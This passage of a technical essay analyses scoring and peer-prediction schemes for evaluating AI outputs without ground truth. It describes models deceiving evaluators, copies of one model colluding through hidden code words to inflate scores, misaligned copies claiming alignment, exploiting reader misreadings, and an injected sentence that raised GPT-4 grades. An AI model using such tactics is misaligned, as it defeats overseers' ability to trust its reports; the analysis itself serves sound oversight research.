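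The sender must also want to move the receiver's belief in one consistent direction. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who could prove how much an object is worth to them. The seller would then charge that full amount, so the buyer gains nothing from complete disclosure. The paper proves that, in a broad class of such cases, voluntary disclosure can come as close as desired to any outcome of a committed signalling scheme. This class does not include an agent that always wants approval.

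Finally, unravelling needs an evaluator who draws the right conclusion from what is missing, and AI judges can mishandle even the evidence they are shown. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases in which a judge listed the evidence for and against, then gave a one-sided verdict even though the evidence was mixed. Most of the judges had usually listed the counterevidence before ruling against it. Two open-weight judges had done so in fewer than half of their cases (27 of 58 and 13 of 37).

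### Does a trained policy have commitment?

A deployed model resembles a committed sender in that its weights stay the same between conversations, so an evaluator with enough checked cases can learn how often its reassuring reports precede faulty work. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue, however, that cheap talk describes AI advisors better, because the advisors write after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a reporting policy that an outsider has verified.

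Training gives another reason for doubt. A committed sender limits its exaggeration because the receiver would discount the signal if it went too far. If the reward model stays fixed while the policy learns, it gives the same signal the same credit however much the policy exaggerates, so the policy doesn't face this limit. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that a long interaction can come to resemble commitment as each side learns the other's strategy. For this to happen in training, evaluators would have to keep adjusting to the policy, and the policy's updates would have to reflect the trust it loses.

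Commitment can also come from outside the model. A developer can register a test plan in advance, as medical journals require for clinical trials, then run it automatically and send the reviewer the complete log. That would prevent the agent from altering or hiding results. An agent that chose the plan could still gain from persuasion, so the reviewer should choose it.

A linear reward has no persuasion gain even without commitment, as long as the evaluator correctly allows for the agent's policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can't do better in any other communication game than in the game with commitment.

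### Language models as persuaders

Some language models can act as the theory predicts when researchers set up the game for them. *Information Bargaining* (2025) screened five models on 62 persuasion problems with known solutions. Only two, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the solutions closely enough for use in further experiments. Li and colleagues wrote the commitment into the set-up, had models write recommendation letters and courtroom arguments, and reproduced results from the classic examples.

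Freer arguments are harder to compare with the theory. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims from debate sites and other collections. The receiver, another language model, stated its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Over 475 cases, DeepSeek-R1 moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points in three. Training a 3-billion-parameter sender on the change in position raised its three-round effect from 0.21 to 0.38. The trained sender also became more persuasive to two models it had not trained against.

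Cheng and You conclude that training can teach principles of information design. But their senders wrote whatever arguments they liked and were not committed to a signalling scheme. Cheng and You also measured change from the receiver's starting position, not from the position it would have reached with complete evidence, so their figures are not persuasion gains in the sense used here. The results also seem to depend heavily on how easily each receiver is persuaded. Before any training, the small sender moved a Mistral model by 1.21 points in one round, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama model.

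### Does preference training produce optimal persuasion?

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) claims, by analogy with Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, that training on human preferences shapes a model's text into a "persuasion-optimal signal". Shin's experiments tested whether models follow instructions about how to do a task, rather than this claim. Across 60 sessions, six models were asked to check 50 files by opening them one by one, with no special emphasis on the method. They never did so, though they usually said they would.

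Shin also showed the text of some sessions to nine raters. The model had followed its instructions in 15 of these sessions, but the raters' majority verdict was wrong on all of them. This supports Shin's point that text alone is a poor guide to what an agent did. It is only weak evidence that the model persuaded the raters, since a persuasive model would have convinced them that it had complied.

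*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a more direct test. An AI shopping assistant received product data in which a feature the buyer wanted was present, absent or unlisted. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters told the buyer the product had the feature.

| Product data | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
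| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unlisted | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, then before training the data confirmed 73% of the assistant's claims that the feature exists, but only 39% afterwards. A buyer who knew these rates and bought only when a claim was at least 50% likely to be confirmed by the data would have bought 40% of the time before training and never afterwards. The signal that would sell most often to this buyer claims the feature whenever the data confirm it and in half of the other cases, which produces sales 67% of the time. Preference training therefore made the assistant claim the feature far more often than the best policy against an informed buyer would. It did raise the assistant's ratings, as we would expect if the evaluators took its claims more or less at face value.

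A weaker version of Shin's claim has better support. Liang and colleagues found that preference training made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, 57.8% more common in the shopping task. The loss to buyers associated with paltering also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 units of utility, in a statistical model that accounted for empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. The loss associated with unverified claims barely changed.

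## Can answers be scored against each other when nobody knows the truth?

Proper scoring rules compare a report with an outcome, but for some questions nobody can supply the outcome. For example, a developer may have no expert who can check a long proof or say which of two designs will be easier to maintain. The developer can instead put the same question to several agents and use peer prediction, which scores each agent's answer by how well it helps predict the other agents' answers.

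### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two agents when their answers match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, show how this can reward a false report. In their example, half of all products are high quality and give 85% of buyers a good experience. The other half are low quality and give only 45% of buyers a good experience. A buyer who has a bad experience suspects low quality, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the first buyer earns a point for matching the next report, claiming a good experience earns 0.54 points on average and admitting a bad one earns 0.46. A model that reviews code faces the same incentive when it finds a bug it expects other reviewers to miss.

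### Scoring the forecast behind an answer

Miller and colleagues still compare each rater with another rater, but they score a forecast instead of rewarding agreement. Each rater reports only their own experience. A central system works out what someone with that experience should expect the next rater to report, and applies a strictly proper score to this forecast. A report of "good" becomes a 71% forecast that the next report will be good, and a report of "bad" becomes a 54% forecast. The buyer with the bad experience believes the chance is 54%, so a truthful report produces a forecast that matches their belief. Under the logarithmic score, it earns −0.69 on average, compared with −0.75 for claiming a good experience.

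Truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium because anyone who expects the others to be truthful would expect a lower score from lying. The system can scale up the scores to make careful work worthwhile, and add a constant so that nobody loses by taking part.

The guarantee has two main conditions. The first is that raters must share a common prior, which the system must know. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) points out that the system needs past reports to estimate its forecasts, so it has trouble with a new kind of question. The second is that different experiences must lead to different forecasts. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory, describes a proposed grading scheme that broke this condition. The scheme scored graders against a statistic that was independent of their own information, so honesty earned nothing extra.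 The internal reviewer in the paper's system rejected the scheme.

Even when both conditions hold, honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If every buyer always reports "good", each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when every buyer is honest. No buyer gains by being the only honest one, because the next buyer will report "good" regardless of their experience.

### Surprisingly common answers

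Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the designer to know the prior. It asks each person for an answer and for a forecast of how everyone else will answer. A proper scoring rule rewards the forecast. The answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so an answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted.

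This favours truthful answers because people who have had an experience expect it to be more common than other people do. If the product in the example is low quality, 55% of buyers report a bad experience, but the typical forecast is only 37%. An answer of "bad" then earns ln(0.55/0.37), or about 0.4 points. If the product is high quality, "bad" is less common than predicted and loses points. A buyer who had a bad experience thinks low quality is 79% likely, and so expects 0.15 points for reporting it truthfully and −0.19 for hiding it.

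The truth serum guarantees a truthful equilibrium only when there are very many respondents. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score for the answers than the truthful one. The truth serum also assumes that people who give the same answer hold the same beliefs about everyone else. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) calls this assumption unreasonable in every setting its authors know of, and replaces it with a common prior and a limit on how people's beliefs respond to what they observe.

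### Agreement beyond chance

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed another approach, in which agents answer many similar questions. Two agents earn a point for agreeing on a question, minus the rate at which their answers would match by chance. The designer estimates that rate from their answers to different questions. Later researchers extended the approach to questions with more than two answers.

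Honest buyers in the example agree 62.5% of the time and would agree 54.5% of the time by chance, so they average 0.08 points. If everyone always says "good", they agree every time, but their chance rate of agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. But if everyone swaps "good" and "bad", they still average 0.08. The scheme therefore removes the reward for giving the same answer regardless of the truth, but gives buyers no reason to prefer honest answers to consistently swapped ones.

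| Scheme | What agents report | What the designer needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for agreement | An answer | Nothing | Nothing in general |
| Peer prediction | An answer | The common prior | Truth is strictly best if the others are truthful |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a forecast of others' answers | Very many agents with a common prior | Truth is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium earns more for the answers |
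| Agreement beyond chance | Answers to many similar questions | Enough questions to estimate chance agreement | No equilibrium pays more than truth, if agents have only one piece of information per question |

### Making the score outweigh a private motive

So far, the agents have cared only about their scores. Bergemann and colleagues use peer scores on agents that also want something else. Their example has two agents and can be told as a decision about whether to release a program that is equally likely to be ready or not. If it is ready, both agents see a good sign. If it isn't, one of them, chosen at random, sees a bad sign and the other sees a good one. Both agents always want the program released, but the developer wants to release it only if it is ready.

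An agent that sees a good sign gives a probability of 2/3 to the other having seen one too, and 1/3 to the other having seen a bad one. An agent that sees a bad sign is certain that the other saw a good one. The designer treats each report as a statement of the matching belief and applies a quadratic score: twice the probability that this belief gave to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of both probabilities. If the other agent is truthful, the expected scores are:

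| What the agent saw | Reports a good sign | Reports a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Good sign | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Bad sign | 7/9 | 1 |

Either lie lowers the agent's score by 2/9 of a point, the squared distance between the two beliefs. The designer orders a release only if both agents report good signs. The reward also subtracts the value that each agent privately puts on a release, and imposes an infinite penalty for disobeying the order. The agents then do best by reporting truthfully and obeying.

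Proposition 7 extends this to any number of types, as long as different types have different beliefs about the other agents. Let δ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types, and M the most an agent could gain privately by posing as another type. If the designer multiplies the score by Λ, a lie lowers the agent's expected score by at least Λδ and gains the agent at most M, so telling the truth is optimal whenever Λ is at least M/δ. With δ = 2/9 and a private gain of 1 point, a multiplier of 4.5 is enough. If one type gave a particular report by the other agent a probability of 51% and another type gave it 50%, δ would be only 0.0002 and the multiplier would need to be 5,000.

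The result therefore depends on the designer being able to make rewards as large as they like. Bergemann and colleagues argue that this assumption is more reasonable for AI systems than for people, because a larger number in a training program costs no money. But many training methods rescale rewards to a standard size, which would cancel the multiplier. The designer must also know what each type believes about the others and be able to observe disobedience.

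Scaling up the scores does not remove untruthful equilibria, because it scales up the rewards in those equilibria too. In the example, one agent could always report a bad sign and the other always a good one, and the program would never be released. The first agent would earn 1 and the second 1/9, and each would earn less by switching. The first would also earn more than the average of 2/3 it would get if both were honest.

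### A small model that scores larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The scheme takes them in pairs, with one as the source and the other as the target. A third model, the expert, predicts the target's answer twice, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source's score is

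ln P(target's answer, given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 10% to 20%, the source earns ln 2, or about 0.69. Every participant takes both roles. To get the expert's probability, a program shows it three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question. The program then reads the probability the expert assigns to each word of the target's actual answer, so the expert doesn't have to write a prediction. The expert could also earn a logarithmic score for its own predictions, but the experiments did not use this reward.

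Unlike Miller and colleagues' design, this one has the expert supply the forecasts, so the designer doesn't need to know the prior. Theorem 1 still assumes that the participants and experts all share a prior. Under that assumption, honest answers and honest predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff.

The proof first shows that a participant cannot gain by changing its answer when everyone else is honest. The change leads the expert to a worse forecast of the target's answer, and the participant's expected loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The proof then shows that no joint pattern of altered answers can beat honesty. In any equilibrium, a participant's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and altering an answer cannot add information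 about another participant's answer.

If all participants swapped true and false and the expert expected it, they would earn as much as by being honest, because a reversible code loses no information. The second step also covers only the participants. An expert scores highest when every answer is perfectly predictable, so it would prefer participants that always give the same answer. Qiu and colleagues prove a further result for participants with differing priors, but that result requires a large and varied pool of models.

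### Recovering truthfulness in training

Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of the 8B model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a collection of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the high-scoring answer in each pair.

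Peer-prediction training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a model judge's ratings of each answer from 1 to 10 worked less well, whether the judge was SmolLM or a model with 7 billion parameters. Peer-prediction training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment is evidence that the score can undo deception, but not that it makes a truthful model more accurate.

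The test was also favourable. Three of the four copies answered honestly, so deceptive answers were in the minority. The pairs were fixed before training began, so the model could not discover new kinds of false answer that score well.

### Peer scores against a model judge

In other experiments, Qiu and colleagues compared how well peer prediction scores and judges' ratings distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better as the participants grew relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size.

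Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer without the source's testimony, but a weak juror depends on it, so an honest source helps the weak juror more and a deceptive one does more damage. The pattern has exceptions. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figure was only 44%, which is worse than chance.

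The results for correctness are less encouraging. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
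| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no quantity tend to be low. The averages for whole subjects fit better, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The juror comparison explains why a strong expert would make the score less informative, but not why wrong answers would score higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

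In most of these tests, the deceptive participants were ordinary models prompted to give false but convincing answers. One test used MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people when it was trained on human feedback, and the results were similar. None of these models had learned to deceive as a way to raise its peer score. The experiments therefore measure how models that already deceive are scored, but they don't show what a model would learn from pursuing a higher score.

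### People who coordinate on a false answer

The main objection to peer prediction is that agents can do well by coordinating on an answer that has nothing to do with the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with about 2,000 online workers. In their game, players are children visiting a house that gives out chocolates and gummy bears in one of two proportions. Each player privately receives one sweet and reports its kind to a clown, who pays according to how the reports compare. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and could see each other's past reports but not talk.

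Each of the four payment rules in the table made truth an equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are truthful | Pay if all always report the same sweet | Games ending with the same report from all | Games ending in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for chocolate, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on chocolate | About 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
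| 3 | $0.90 | Not an equilibrium | None | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 for either | Under 2% | None |

In the first two games, players found the profitable false answers without talking to each other. The last two rules discouraged this but did not get the groups to answer truthfully. When other workers played alone for a fixed $0.90 per round, two thirds of them were truthful throughout, compared with 15% to 20% under rules 1, 3 and 4.

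The game was a hard test for peer prediction because the instructions made clear that false claims were acceptable, and the players were given their information, so the payments had no effort to encourage. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that such payments may suit cases where truthful reporting takes much more effort than strategic reporting.

The Bayesian truth serum has worked better with people. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items were made up. The scores heavily penalized claims to recognize the made-up items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. In a 2012 survey by other researchers, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices under the truth serum than without it. But Lehman (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms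 in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and found limited and generally weak evidence that they affect truth-telling. Many are also too complex to explain to participants.

Theorists have responded to the objection with payments under which truth earns more than the alternatives. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope* analyses every equilibrium of the original method, including those in which agents behave differently from one another or at random, and adjusts the payments to make truth the natural choice. Higher pay may not be enough, though. Under the fourth rule in the sweets game, truthful reports paid more than three times as much as uniform ones, but no group settled on them.

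### Cheap signals and spot checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) object in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the schemes that make truth-telling the equilibrium with the highest reward assume agents have only one piece of information about each item. A student grading essays, for example, can read them carefully or just check their length. Suppose half the essays are good, and a careful grader judges 90% of essays correctly. Two careful graders agree 82% of the time, which is 32 percentage points above chance, so each earns 0.32 points. If both instead skip the reading and pass every essay longer than the median, they always agree, which is 50 percentage points above chance, so each earns 0.5 points.

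The paper proves that, if careful reading takes effort, any scheme that relies only on the agents' reports and assumes no knowledge of how their information is distributed will, in some setting, lead every agent to prefer a false equilibrium to the truthful one. Comparing reports does not reveal which signal they are based on, so the scheme must reward agreement on a signal that takes less effort to read as much as agreement on quality when both follow the same pattern.

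A designer who can check a few answers has a simpler option. With probability p, a trusted grader also grades the essay, and the student's reward depends on agreement with that grade. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. If a careful grade earns 0.4 points more than a guess when checked, and the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, honest work is worthwhile as long as p is at least 25%, whatever the other students do.

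Replacing the fixed payment with peer scores increases the number of checks needed, because when everyone else grades by length, a careful student loses the peer score they would have earned by agreeing. In the example, careful grading becomes the best-paid equilibrium only if the trusted grader checks at least 48% of essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, under conditions that cover all the general schemes they know of, adding peer scores never reduces the number of checks required. Their result requires a trusted grader whose marks are right on average, so it doesn't apply where nobody can check even a sample.

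### When all participants are copies of one model

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens as more participants deceive, using four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert. When one copy deceived, it scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three deceived, the deceptive answers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies deceived, but results were mixed when three did. They also used the small expert to compare a copy's honest and deceptive answers while holding the other copies' answers fixed. The honest answer scored higher on average, however many others deceived. The deceptive copies shared an instruction but did not plan their answers together, so this is a mild form of collusion.

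The score might measure only similarity to a majority. To check this, Qiu and colleagues repeated their tests with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and found the same trend with size.

Copies of one model also share their mistakes. If they all have the same misconception, their honest answers will agree and predict one another well. Peer prediction then rewards an honest but wrong answer, and a copy that happened to get the question right would score lower. Adding more copies doesn't help, because they provide no independent information.

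An equilibrium only rules out gains for an agent that changes its answer alone. If one set of weights produces all the answers, a training update changes every copy at once, so a false answer that would fail for a single copy can succeed when all of them give it. Suppose a model's copies know that they are either all aligned with the developer's aims or all misaligned. Under the quadratic score of Bergemann and colleagues, a misaligned copy that expects the others to admit misalignment earns 1 for admitting it too and −1 for claiming to be aligned. If all the misaligned copies claim to be aligned, each still earns 1 and keeps whatever it privately gains from the lie. Proposition 7 still holds, because it compares each agent's report only with other reports that the same agent could make.

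Copies could also find simple signals that people would miss. For example, they could end every answer with one of 1,000 code words, chosen by a fixed rule from the wording of the question. Suppose the expert learns from earlier examples that the code words always match but cannot work out the rule. Seeing the source's code word then raises the probability the expert gives to the target's from one in a thousand to near certainty. This raises the score by as much as ln 1,000, or 6.9 points, whether the answers are true or false, while a truthful yes-or-no answer can earn at most 0.69 on average. Theorem 1 does not rule out such signals, because it assumes that each participant has only one private answer to report or alter.

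Using models from different developers would make shared mistakes and private codes less likely, but models trained on similar text may still share many errors. Penalizing disagreement more heavily would not help because, as Bergemann and colleagues note, agents can avoid the penalty by all taking the same fixed action. Spot checks avoid the problem because they score each copy against a trusted answer, so agreement among the copies is not rewarded.

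## Can the guarantees cover free text?

A proper scoring rule scores the probabilities a forecaster gives to each outcome on a known list. Most language model output doesn't come in that form. A bug report makes many claims at once, nobody decided beforehand which claims it could make, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Something has to turn the text into numbers before a scoring rule can apply, and any guarantee then depends on that step too.

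Short answers need the least conversion. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model answers forecasting questions in a few words and gives the probability that its answer is right. The reward uses the same formula as Damani and colleagues, so the grader only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the correct answer.

### Which summaries a score can elicit

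A text summarizes what its writer believes, and scores can elicit only some kinds of summary. A score elicits a summary if reporting the summary's true value always gives the best expected score. *Eliciting properties of probability distributions* (Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, 2008) studies which summaries can be elicited. For example, when a writer estimates how many minutes an installation will take, squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median.

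No score elicits the variance on its own. An agent certain of 10 minutes has a variance of zero, and so does one certain of 20. An agent that considers 10 and 20 equally likely has a variance of 25, but its expected score for any report is the average of the other two agents' scores for that report. A score that makes zero the best report for the first two agents therefore also makes it the best report for the third. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) traces this argument to Osband in 1985. A grader who wants the variance can ask for the mean and the mean of the squares, here 15 and 250, and calculate 250 − 15² = 25.

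The single most likely value, or mode, is harder to elicit. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that no score elicits it for continuous quantities in general. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that it also can't be elicited indirectly by calculating it from a few other summaries of a standard kind. When there is a finite list of answers, however, the zero-one score elicits the most likely one, which is a reason to reduce a text to a fixed list of points before scoring it.

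### From a review to a list of points

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, do this for courses in which students review each other's homework. The instructor also reviews some of the submissions, and those reviews serve as the reference. The method has four steps:

1. A language model summarizes all the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
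2. The model marks each instructor review as positive or negative on each point. The share of positive marks gives the prior probability for that point.
3. The model reads a student's review and marks each point as positive, negative or not mentioned.
4. A formula compares the student's marks with the instructor's and applies a proper score.

The language model only summarizes and reads text; it does not set the score. The table shows one of the formulas that Wu and Hartline use, for a fault that the instructor finds in 20% of submissions.

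| Student's review | Instructor found the fault | Instructor found no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault | 1 | 0.375 |
| Reports no fault | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework expects 0.5 from any of the three reports, while one who knows the answer does best by giving it.

Wu and Hartline assume that students either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond the prior. Without this assumption, the formula rewards bluffing. A student who thinks the fault is 30% likely expects a score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.56 for reporting it as certain, more than the 0.5 for saying nothing. The formula elicits only whether the student's belief is above or below the prior. A designer who wants more detail could have the model convert "likely correct" to a probability, such as 70%, and apply the Brier score.

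### Perfect and imperfect reading

If the language model reads every text correctly, the whole method is proper under Wu and Hartline's assumption, because the marks then match what the student wrote and the formula is proper for the marks.

Wu and Hartline also prove that, even if the model makes mistakes, a student who hasn't looked at the submission cannot expect to score more than by writing "I don't know", however they word the review. The model turns any review into some set of marks. To this student, the submission's reference review could equally be any of the instructor's reviews of the assignment, and no fixed set of marks has a higher expected score than the prior against a random draw from those reviews.

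Asking GPT-4 directly for a score gives no such protection. Wu and Hartline added a sentence to student reviews with an instruction to score slightly higher. The average score rose by 10 to 14% of the scale, even though the prompt included a warning about manipulation.

The result doesn't cover a student who has read the homework, and Wu and Hartline acknowledge that reading errors may make it worthwhile for such a student to lie. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, state a stronger theorem, which they credit to Wu and Hartline. It says the method stays proper if the model's chance of inverting any given report is below one half, because a text meaning "fault" then produces the mark "fault" more often than a text meaning "no fault" does. But the condition has to hold for every text separately. Wu and Hartline ran GPT-4 with almost no randomness, so it would nearly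 always read the same text the same way, and its chance of misreading that text would be close to 0 or 1. The condition then comes close to requiring that the model never inverts anything a student might write.

### Fitting the score to an instructor's marks

Many proper scores exist, but most don't resemble the marks an instructor would give, so Lu, Wu and colleagues search for the one that comes closest. For each point, a score has six numbers, one for each combination of the student's three possible reports and the instructor's two possible verdicts. Their program chooses these numbers to minimize the average squared difference from the instructor's marks, subject to two constraints. For each verdict, the matching report must score at least as much as any other, and a student who knows only the prior must do best by staying silent. The problem is convex, so a simple gradient search can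 find the optimum.

In two algorithms classes with 22 assignments, the fitted score correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's marks out of ten, compared with 0.29 for the better of two unfitted versions of Wu and Hartline's method. Its average squared error was 1.7, compared with 3.7 for giving every review the same mark. Each assignment had only about 23 student reviews, and each point adds six numbers to fit, so a score fitted to one class may not suit the next.

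The fit also weakens some incentives. The fitted score hardly depended on what students reported about points that mattered little to the instructor, such as whether a submission was well structured. The score is still proper on those points, but it gives students almost no reason to report truthfully.

### An answer with three claims

Suppose a coding agent writes how confident it is that the drivers load, that CUDA works, and that older programs still run. A reliable test will later settle all three. A reading model records the three numbers, and a program adds up their Brier scores. The last two columns show what happens if the reading model gets the statement about CUDA backwards, perhaps because it mistakes an error code for a sign of success.

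| Point | Agent's belief | Correct reading, truthful text | CUDA misread, truthful text | CUDA misread, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers load | 90% | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| CUDA works | 10% | −0.09 | −0.73 | −0.09 |
| Older programs run | 80% | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Total | | −0.34 | −0.98 | −0.34 |

With correct reading, the misreporting gain is zero. With the misreading, the agent has to write 90% to get 10% into the record, and doing so raises its expected score by 0.64. The scoring rule itself still works, because the agent earns most when the record matches its belief. The whole gain comes from the reading step. Under the Brier score, it is

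misreporting gain = (record from the best truthful text − belief)² − (record from the best text of any kind − belief)²,

added up over the points. If some other truthful wording would make the model record 10%, the gain disappears.

A misreading can also remove the penalty for exaggeration. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.1 if users conclude that CUDA probably works. If the model reads the answer correctly, the agent would have to claim at least 50% to earn the bonus, which lowers its expected score by at least 0.16, more than the bonus adds. But if a confident opening with a vague footnote convinces users while the model still records 10%, the agent gets the bonus without lowering its score.

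In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) studies the related problem of a report that influences the record used to score it. Suppose this influence, together with any bias in the evaluator, changes the probability of any recorded result by at most ε, and the possible payments for a report differ by at most L. The advantage of truthful reporting then shrinks by at most 2Lε, and Della Penna gives an example that reaches this limit. For one Brier score, L is 1, so a shift of 10 percentage points could cancel an advantage of up to 0.2. The remedy is to produce the reference record without showing the evaluator the report. This remedy doesn't solve the footnote problem, because Della Penna counts a report as faithful if the official record made from it is accurate, regardless of how people understand its wording.

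### Omission, implication and emphasis

A claim-by-claim score needs a rule for points that the agent leaves out. If these points score 0, the agent in the example does best to write nothing, because it expects a negative score on every point it mentions. Wu and Hartline instead treat an omitted point as a report of the prior. If the prior for each point were 50%, each omission would score −0.25, and the agent would do better by stating any of its three beliefs.

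This protects only the points on the list. A student who finds a fault that appears in none of the instructor's reviews earns nothing for reporting it. If the fault is on the list but the instructor overlooked it in this submission, Wu and Hartline's program records that there was no fault, and the student in the earlier table gets 0.375 instead of 1. Their most consistent version also scores only the two topics with the most points, to avoid rewarding easy comments on matters such as length. Students can then write anything about the other topics without affecting their score.

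True statements can also imply something false. "The installer printed no errors" is true if the agent turned off error messages, but most people would infer that the installation worked. Adding "CUDA works" to the list helps only if the reading model records what people would infer as well as what the text states. Emphasis is harder to capture. A report that opens with two successes and mentions the failed installation in its last line can produce the same three records as one that opens with the failure, even though a hurried user may act differently on the two reports.

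### Scoring the reader's forecast

Another approach is to score what someone believes after reading the text. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a trivia question whose answer is known and has a model write a paragraph on its subject. A reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right one. The model does best if its paragraph leads the reader to the same probabilities that the model assigns. What the paragraph omits, implies or emphasizes therefore affects the reward whenever it changes the reader's forecast, but only for the questions the trainers ask.

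For training, Band and colleagues replace human readers with two models. One lists the possible answers found in a paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. The second model assigns each probability separately, so they may not add up to 100%. Without a correction, the policy could gain by writing paragraphs that make every answer look certain. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the total isn't 100%, and prove that a large enough penalty makes the score strictly proper again.

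They trained Llama 2 7B in this way and compared it with a version trained to give correct answers. Readers who used the first model's paragraphs made forecasts that were much better calibrated and about as accurate. This was true for human and simulated readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science questions. The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply to people who rely entirely on the text.

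The guarantee applies to the reader used in training. Suppose this reader is too cautious and moves every stated probability halfway towards 50%. A model that believes 75% then scores best by stating 100%, because the reader will forecast 75%, but a person who takes the text literally would believe 100%. Band and colleagues limit such effects with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and their tests with people suggest that the training reader was close enough to human readers in this case.

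Some wording remains ambiguous for any reader. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model gave 75% confidence that he had been chief designer for teams "like Ferrari and McLaren". The 75% could apply to Ferrari, McLaren or both. Band and colleagues also found that vagueness can raise measured accuracy. On biographies, a model that had learned to express confidence but had not yet been trained on readers' forecasts made a higher share of correct claims than the model trained for correctness. They attribute this to the first model's claims being less precise.

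### Scoring one review by another

When there is no reference answer, a designer can compare texts with each other. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies peer prediction to written reviews. As in Qiu and colleagues' scheme, a reviewer's score depends on the probability that a language model assigns to another reviewer's text, given the reviewer's own text.

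Two reviews can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to insight, such as similar style or repeated phrases from the abstract. To reduce the effect of style, Lu, Xu and colleagues have a model rewrite both reviews in a standard format. In a second version of the scheme, they also show the predicting model the abstract, so a review that only restates it adds nothing to the prediction.

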